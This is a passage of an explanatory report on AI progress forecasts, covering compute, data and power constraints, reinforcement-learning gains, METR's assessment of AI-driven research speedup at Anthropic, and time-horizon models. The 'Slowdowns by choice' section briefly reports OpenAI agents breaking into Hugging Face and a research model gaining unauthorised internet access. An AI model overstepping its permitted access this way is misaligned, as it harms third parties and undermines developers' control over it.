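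Training runs can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a leading run occupies about 2.5% of installed capacity, and that this capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. If runs stop getting longer but their compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, that share roughly doubles every year and passes a third after four years. A single run's share would probably stop growing before then, because several companies compete for the same chips and also need them to run experiments and serve customers.

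More chips need more power. The power needed for a leading training run has been growing about 2.1-fold a year and would reach roughly 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Epoch AI thinks this won't necessarily hold companies back, since they can spread a run over several sites and build their own gas plants or solar farms with batteries.

Chip production may be harder to speed up. In the discussion below Nesov's essay, one commenter expected a shortage of factory capacity around 2028. Another estimated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. At that share, AI companies can easily expand for now by taking over capacity from other customers. Once they have taken most of it, growth depends on new factories, which take four to five years to build.

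### When the text runs out

Compute is useful for pretraining only if a company has enough data to go with it. The optimal amount of training text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. Epoch AI estimates that there are 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text written by people, and expects the largest training runs to use all of it before 2030, possibly before 2027.

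Nesov thinks the shortage is worse than it looks because modern models are often sparse, meaning that only a small part of the network processes each token. Sparse models need less compute for the same performance but much more text. He estimates that a very sparse model would ideally use 400 trillion tokens if trained on a 2026 system, and 1,400 trillion if trained on a $140 billion system in 2028 or 2029. Companies that disclosed their datasets in 2025 had used 36 to 40 trillion.

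Companies can reuse the same text. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov cites, repeating data up to about five times worked nearly as well as using an equal amount of new data, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. With five repetitions, 40 trillion tokens would be about as useful as 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 model needs. The later model would have to read 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov doubts would work well. One commenter thought even five repetitions might be too many, because very large datasets already contain the same ideas in many different words.

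Epoch AI is more optimistic because models can also learn from images, video and synthetic data (text generated by models). It estimates that images, video and audio might increase the supply of data tenfold, but it isn't clear how much they would improve reasoning or programming. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, started its reasoning training with perhaps tens of millions of tokens of human data and generated trillions. A shortage of text would therefore probably make extra compute less effective, especially for skills that are hard to check, rather than stop progress suddenly.

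### A gain that companies can make only once

Reinforcement learning probably sped up progress in 2024 and 2025, but companies can't repeat the same increase in the compute they use for it. When they began to train reasoning models, reinforcement learning used only a small share of their training compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total training compute.

Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, then increases that amount tenfold every year while its total training compute grows fourfold. The share rises to 2.5% after one year, 6% after two, 16% after three and 39% after four. A fifth year at these rates would leave almost nothing for pretraining. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the total.

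*METR Time Horizons* estimates how much companies gained. A time horizon that doubles every three and a half months for two years ends up about ten times as long as one that doubles every seven months. That equals two extra years of progress at the old seven-month pace, which the essay forecast would return in 2026 or 2027.

It is unclear whether progress has returned to its earlier, slower trend, partly because METR's tasks are now too short for the best models. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the 80% time horizon seemed to have returned to its slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. But the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at its faster pace in autumn 2026, perhaps partly because faster growth in OpenAI's pretraining had made up for some of the lost growth. The one-time gain is real, but the general slowdown that some people expected soon after it has not happened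 so far.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or draws out those that the base model already has. Nesov cites two experiments that suggest the latter. In one, additional training on just 1,000 worked solutions made an ordinary model about as good as models trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, researchers let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given a few attempts, but their base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

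A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 400 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise the chance per attempt to 60% without teaching the model anything new, while leaving it unable to find some rarer solutions. The higher success rate would still be very useful, because outside a test there is often no way to tell which of the 400 attempts is right.

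The experiments used fairly little training, so they don't show what much more training would do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, gained new abilities through reinforcement learning, but nobody had publicly demonstrated this for language models when Nesov wrote. If reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities, its benefits depend on the base model, and a slowdown in pretraining would eventually slow progress in reasoning too.

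### Growth to 2030 and afterwards

*AI in 2030* examines compute, investment, data, chips and power, and finds no obstacle that clearly prevents current trends from continuing until 2030. If they do continue, the largest model in 2030 would use about 10^29 operations of training compute, a thousand times as much as the largest models used at the time of the report. The cluster to train it would cost around $200 billion. Epoch AI adds that companies had already committed to the clusters that would keep growth on trend until 2028.

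Epoch AI's forecast is fairly close to Nesov's, although the two seem to conflict. Nesov's $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028, half of what Epoch AI expects by 2030. He predicts a slowdown after that, but Epoch AI's forecast ends in 2030. In both forecasts, growth also depends on investment. Epoch AI thinks AI will probably earn enough to justify the spending until 2030, while Nesov doubts that spending can keep growing after about 2029 without a transformative success.

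They may also disagree about how severe the slowdown would be. One commenter thought chip production could keep growing 1.3-fold a year while chips improved 1.2-fold a year, so compute would grow almost 1.6-fold a year rather than 1.4-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. Nvidia and other suppliers could also accept lower profits, but Nesov calculates that eliminating all avoidable margins would save less than three years.

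Nesov later estimated that by 2029–2031, compute would grow to 100 to 400 times that of the best models of late 2025. At 3.55-fold a year, that would take three and a half to five years. He expected a first, smaller slowdown after 2026 if companies don't have training systems of about five gigawatts by 2028, and a second after 2028–2030, when funding mostly stops growing. He also thought companies could gain a lot by using existing methods well, because in the rush they had often adopted the first version that worked.

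The evidence is therefore fairly strong that growth in compute will slow sharply around 2030 unless AI earns enough to pay for much larger clusters. The evidence that growth must slow as early as 2027 is weaker. AI systems that could do valuable research might well earn enough to pay for those clusters, so they could postpone the slowdown if they arrive before the money runs out.

### Whether algorithms would slow down too

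If compute grew more slowly, researchers would probably also find better algorithms more slowly, because they need compute to test ideas. Epoch AI expects companies to run fewer or smaller experiments in that case. Many of the most important algorithmic improvements have helped only large models, and small experiments are a poor way to test those.

Greenblatt's formula for combining labour and experiment compute gives a rough estimate of how slower growth in these inputs would affect research effort. If a company's staff grows 2.3-fold a year and its experiment compute 3.3-fold, research effort grows about 2.7-fold. If only compute growth drops, to 1.4-fold, research effort grows about 1.8-fold. If the company also stops hiring for lack of money, research effort grows less than 1.2-fold.

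Algorithmic progress would not slow immediately, though. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies would learn to use what they had better, and a large increase in compute takes time to exploit. In the earlier example of a company whose research effort stops growing, the rate also halves after about two years. If compute growth slows by 2029, the effect on capabilities might therefore not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

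This delay gives AI more time to reach the research threshold, and forecasters use models to estimate how much the threshold itself would move. The reinforcement-learning gain also shows that a new method can speed up progress without faster growth in total compute. But such discoveries are hard to predict, and this one depended on earlier growth in compute. Slower growth in inputs would probably slow gains a lot after a few years, unless AI takes over a large part of the research.

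### Slowdowns by choice

Companies can also slow down deliberately. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The month before, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October without internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that new safety requirements slow its releases.

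Anthropic went further at the end of November, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

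These delays are too short to produce a plateau. If a company normally pretrains a new model once a year, adding six weeks to every cycle slows it by about 10%. Outsiders can't verify how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual. Companies also keep building data centres during a pause, so they can make up some of the lost time when they resume. The big four's spending plans for 2026 barely changed between July and October, although OpenAI paused training twice in that period.

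Legislation could have a larger effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development but proposes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Such a rule would slow the feedback loop even if compute and money kept growing. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

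There were no new laws by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, opposes Amodei's plan because large companies could afford to follow the rules but startups could not. Competition also makes voluntary restraint difficult. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

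A shortage of money or chips could stop progress at any level of ability, but companies have chosen to slow down because their models became dangerous or looked likely to speed up AI research. A plateau caused by such a choice is therefore more likely to come near or after the point when AI systems can do useful machine-learning research than well before it.

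## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Outsiders have rarely had the data to check whether AI does enough useful research to measurably speed up AI progress. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

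### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined a wide range of internal records. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reprints METR's list, which includes:

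- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and model strength in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute, staff numbers, and which people had produced which advances
- lines of code, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

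The redactions are a bigger problem for readers. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That may well be true, but outsiders can check little besides the benchmark analysis.

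### How METR estimated the speedup

METR's benchmark analysis uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. METR dated models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access to them. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

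The unreleased models strongly affect how the data look. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually strong model adds 8 points at once. A line through the models released that year would be almost twice as steep as before, even if progress then returned to its old pace. We would need scores from later models to tell whether the change lasted.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, might have been a one-time jump of this kind. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic had perhaps trained it with an unusually large amount of compute, and that later models would return to a slower pace. But METR also had scores for three newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed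 up its own development?* Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says these models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

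Such assumptions matter a lot when models are close to the maximum score. If ability and score follow a logistic curve (an S-shape that flattens at both ends), an improvement from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large a gain in ability as one from 50% to 55%. A different curve would give a different ratio. Anthropic's benchmarks have increasingly run out of tasks that its best models fail, so the shape of the curve near the top affects the result more and more.

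The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but if Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks, a true speedup of around 1.9 is more plausible.

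METR gives other reasons it might be overestimating the speedup. The index uses tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% faster, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Record scores on the public index have risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024, so part of Anthropic's speedup may have come from catching up with its rivals.

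The true figure might also be higher, because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR had not expected a clear speedup, because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on growing compute. After weighing the public and redacted evidence, most of the team settled on a speedup of about 2x, but said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them.

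### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, which makes Forecasting AI Futures' explanation much less convincing for the year as a whole. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speedup, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress is really 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

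The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Brinsa reports both accounts, which could be correct for different teams.

Most of the benefit comes from AI assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without humans, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon.

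### Whether experiment compute explains part of it

A company can speed up research by using more compute for experiments, even if the compute for its final training runs grows no faster than before. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that AI therefore accounts for less than 50% of the speedup. He uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute.

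When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable. In the formula, the benefit of another chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI doubles effective labour, the company has a reason to double its experiment compute too, which restores the ratio. Research then goes twice as fast, with labour contributing 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute 45%. If the two together account for METR's 80%, AI's direct share is 44% and experiment compute's is 36%.

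This matters for estimates of uplift, which is how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. The table shows how much uplift among Anthropic's researchers would explain a speedup of 1.9 under the formula. The calculation counts only compute beyond its usual growth, because the earlier pace already included that growth. The last column assumes, as Greenblatt does, that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which did not speed up.

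| Experiment compute compared with trend | Uplift needed if all progress comes from research | Uplift needed if a third comes from training runs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace with a fairly modest uplift if it also expanded its experiments quickly. But the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that normally kept up with it would have needed about 6.6 times as much experiment compute within a year to double its compute relative to trend. Anthropic had more money than most to pay for this, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year by Todd's estimate, but its customers have also needed many more chips.

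Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, and he assumes that additional compute costs the same however much the company uses. That is probably false when chips are scarce. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that under sensible spending, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time compute use doubles. Alternatively, the share could be that high if Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment that would have been worthwhile, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

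METR has seen internal data that Tadepalli has not, but the explanation it publicly rules out concerns training compute, so his objection stands as far as outsiders can tell. The two sides may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, the extra compute would not have been worth buying without AI. METR could then reasonably credit AI with that part of the gain, and Tadepalli thinks METR may have counted it that way.

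The distinction matters if the supply of chips slows. Suppose AI makes researchers 1.9 times as productive and the company expands its experiment compute to match, so research goes 1.9 times as fast. If compute grew only at its usual rate, research would go about 1.4 times as fast. Part of the speedup METR measured might therefore disappear in a chip shortage, even if the AI systems remained just as useful.

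### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company.

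METR (2026) had already criticized a survey of this kind in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to estimate their own gains from AI accurately.

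It is also unclear what employees mean when they report a large productivity gain. According to Redwood Research, a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in their thinking and meetings. Someone who uses AI to run 12 analyses in the time that one used to take may feel 12 times as productive, but most of those analyses might not have been worth doing by hand.

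Even so, the polls fit the top of METR's range, though they are hard to reconcile with its central estimate. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold uplift in labour would make research about 3.9 times as fast if experiment compute stayed at its usual level. If research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, overall progress would then be about three times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

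Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that researchers produce more than twice as much in total. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his modelling. Suppose coding has a weight of one third in a formula for research output like Greenblatt's. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, then doubles a researcher's output. But if AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises to about 1.6 times its previous level.

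### Anthropic's own estimates

By August, Anthropic had come close to METR's conclusion. It said in its public risk report that month that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

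METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main findings. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the main findings. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

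Anthropic also estimates the speedup in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and a later figure in the card for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. METR's 1.9 came from adding newer unreleased models. The last two figures measure the same trend with different amounts of data, so they don't independently confirm each other. Nor do the three figures show that the speedup grew from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks.

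McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That report could fill some of the gaps, especially if it showed how fast experiment compute had grown.

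### Other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the evidence from Anthropic's competitors is less direct. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster, which the company attributes mainly to investment in research and compute. OpenAI's agents also succeed more often than they used to, so they have become more useful, but their success rates don't measure how much faster OpenAI makes progress.

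Another way to look for a speedup is to count public discoveries. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such records don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose or on what its employees believe about their own productivity. But a company can improve its models faster without publishing more discoveries, and people may find more software vulnerabilities with AI even if AI research itself hasn't sped up. These counts are therefore useful for checking whether AI helps with research in general, but data from inside the companies would be much better evidence of a speedup in AI research.

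Independent assessments of several companies would help separate AI's effect from the circumstances of one company. If AI is the main cause, other companies with similar models and use of agents should also have sped up. Their speedups would probably differ more if hiring, catching up or a surge in experiment compute explains most of Anthropic's gain.

### Which threshold AI has passed

The evidence suggests that AI passed the research threshold at Anthropic by October 2026. AI speeds up progress by about 70% over the old pace using METR's figures, and by about 40% using Tadepalli's 44% share. The effect becomes hard to distinguish from other causes only if both the overall speedup and AI's share are near the low end, as with a speedup of 1.3 and a 44% share, where AI increases the pace by just 13%.

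AI already appears to be useful in machine-learning research as an assistant and a coder. METR's finding is consistent with the experiments in which agents failed at open-ended research, and it does not show that AI has become a directed researcher, let alone an autonomous developer.

The speedup also appears too small to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, that would require AI to raise research effort by about 15% for each additional point on the capabilities index. An uplift of 3.2x over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is about 7.5% per point, half the required rate. An uplift of 4.7x gives about 10%. Both figures err on the high side, because Anthropic was using stronger models than Opus 4.8 by October and because they ignore how the compute available for experiments limits research.

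### The next 12 months and the years after

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. This is decent evidence against a plateau in 2027, but METR isn't confident in its assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the details.

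The finding is weak evidence about 2028 to 2030, because a 12-month forecast from October 2026 covers a period for which companies have already ordered most of their chips and started most of their data centres. The strongest reasons to expect a slowdown are the cost of larger training systems and the time it takes to build chip factories, and both concern later years. Compute for experiments may also look plentiful now only because Anthropic can keep buying more, an argument Barlark attributes to Tadepalli. If so, experiments will avoid a compute bottleneck only while spending keeps growing, and that growth could end around 2030.

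A faster pace now could still change whether AI systems can do useful research before progress levels off. Suppose that in October 2026 they were six years away from being directed researchers at Anthropic's earlier pace. At 1.3 times that pace, they would get there in about May 2031, when a sharp slowdown in compute growth could already have begun. At twice that pace, they would get there in October 2029, shortly before the slowdown is likely, and at three times that pace, in October 2028.

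## Which comes first in the forecasting models

Most forecasting models calculate only when AI will be able to do useful machine-learning research. Modelers choose in advance how fast compute and staff will grow, so any slowdown in that growth is an assumption. Whether a model shows progress leveling off first depends heavily on that assumption. A slowdown can keep AI from reaching the research threshold only if it starts early enough and reduces yearly gains enough.

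AI already measurably speeds up progress at Anthropic, so these forecasts concern stricter thresholds, which range from fully automated coding to research without people.

### A timeline for long tasks

A simple extrapolation shows how the two dates interact. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model METR had measured by March 2026, had an 80% time horizon of about 3.1 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 5.8 doublings, and reaching a year, about 2,000 hours, would take 9.3. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Suppose that money or chips run short and the doubling time rises from four months to eight in January 2029.

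METR's benchmark may be the wrong place to start, because AI does much worse on real work. After adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on OpenAI's internal tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. The last two rows of the table start from 16 minutes in October 2026.

| Target at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4, then every 8 from 2029 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 7, then every 14 from 2029 |
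|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task, METR's benchmark | February 2028 | February 2028 | July 2029 | early 2030 |
| One-year task, METR's benchmark | April 2029 | summer 2029 | August 2031 | early 2034 |
| One-month task, OpenAI's internal work | November 2029 | September 2030 | March 2032 | May 2035 |
| One-year task, OpenAI's internal work | early 2031 | February 2033 | April 2034 | July 2039 |

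The slowdown makes little difference if progress is fast before it begins. At four months per doubling, AI would by January 2029 have completed 8.5 of the 9.3 doublings needed to reach a year-long benchmark task, so halving the pace then would delay reaching it by only about three months. At seven months per doubling, almost half the doublings would remain, and the same slowdown would cause a delay of more than two and a half years.

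The starting point matters about as much as the slowdown. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam compares the company data with what current capability scores imply for METR's benchmark and gets a far larger gap, a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. A factor of three adds six to 11 months to the forecast, while a factor of 33 adds between 20 months and almost three years. Naam also thinks the gap is growing, whereas Redwood Research saw no sign of rapid growth.

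Some of Naam's gap probably comes from researchers stepping in before an agent has failed, so the last two rows likely understate what AI can do. The first two rows likely overstate what it can do in real research, because benchmark tasks are tidier. Redwood Research found that the 50% horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. It seems to be about 20 times longer on large programming tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks, while Redwood had expected it to be about four times longer.

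### What METR's longer tasks show

METR's earlier tasks were too short to reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the problem was already visible in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought 40 hours would be surprisingly high.

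METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, AI has reached the top of Cotra's expected range before the end of the year.

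Other evidence points to a similar pace. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The record score has recently risen by 14 to 16 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam reports this estimate but considers it misleading about real research.

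AI could also reach the one-month time-horizon target in the table and still be unable to decide what to research. Models did badly on the tasks in METR's new set that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

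### If compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the strongest quantitative support for an early plateau. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to the usual research equation, but experiment compute is the only kind of research effort. If training compute and experiment compute grow together at a steady rate, then

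growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The paper estimates it at about 0.45. Inside the brackets, the 1 is the direct effect of more training compute, and λ/β is the effect of the better algorithms that researchers find with more experiments. The paper uses about 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon grows almost 0.9 times as fast as compute. If γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

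To check whether γ stays constant, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company used the same methods across its family, so differences in ability within a family come mostly from compute. The horizons for Llama come from METR's tasks, and those for Qwen are estimates based on other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the companies used their training compute. The line levelled off slightly at the top, though, and two families are not much evidence, as the paper acknowledges.

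The paper takes future compute from OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. On this projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. More distant targets are delayed more, because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The delays also grow if γ falls as models get larger. A one-week horizon at 50% success arrives two years late if γ is constant, and seven years late if it falls as the two families suggest it might.

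These long delays depend on the assumption that labour does not limit research, which, according to the paper, rules out a feedback loop based on software alone. An appendix adds human researchers and assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the added researchers barely change the result. By the same formula, research labour would have to grow about sixfold a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. No company can hire that fast, but AI agents might supply that much additional labour for a few years.

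Progress since 2025 also doesn't fit strict proportionality well. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in January 2028. If the new reading is right, it reached that level in autumn 2026, although the growth rate of compute did not come close to doubling. Some of the extra speed may come from the one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, so a slowdown in compute could still slow progress. But a 50% horizon of one month is now only about two doublings away. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach it around the end of 2027, before compute slows in OpenAI's projection.

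### If inputs slow but progress continues

A slowdown in inputs need not come with a plateau in automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, has only eight parameters. Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and compute contribute, and β again measures how fast improvements get harder to find. The term L / (1 − f) applies Amdahl's law. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, people have 100 times as much time for each remaining task.

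The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa estimates that effective compute has to grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold for f to rise from 50% to 73%. On the same curve, it has to grow roughly a thousandfold to 240-million-fold for f to rise from 50% to 99%. He assumes that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in January 2026. At that pace, the rise from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

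Kwa's model assumes a slowdown much like the one predicted by people who expect an early plateau. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, after which its growth gradually falls to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. In the median simulation, AI still automates 99% of AI research in 2032. The decline in compute growth is gentle, and better software makes up for much of it. Software also improves in Whitfill and colleagues' model, but AI does not speed up that improvement.

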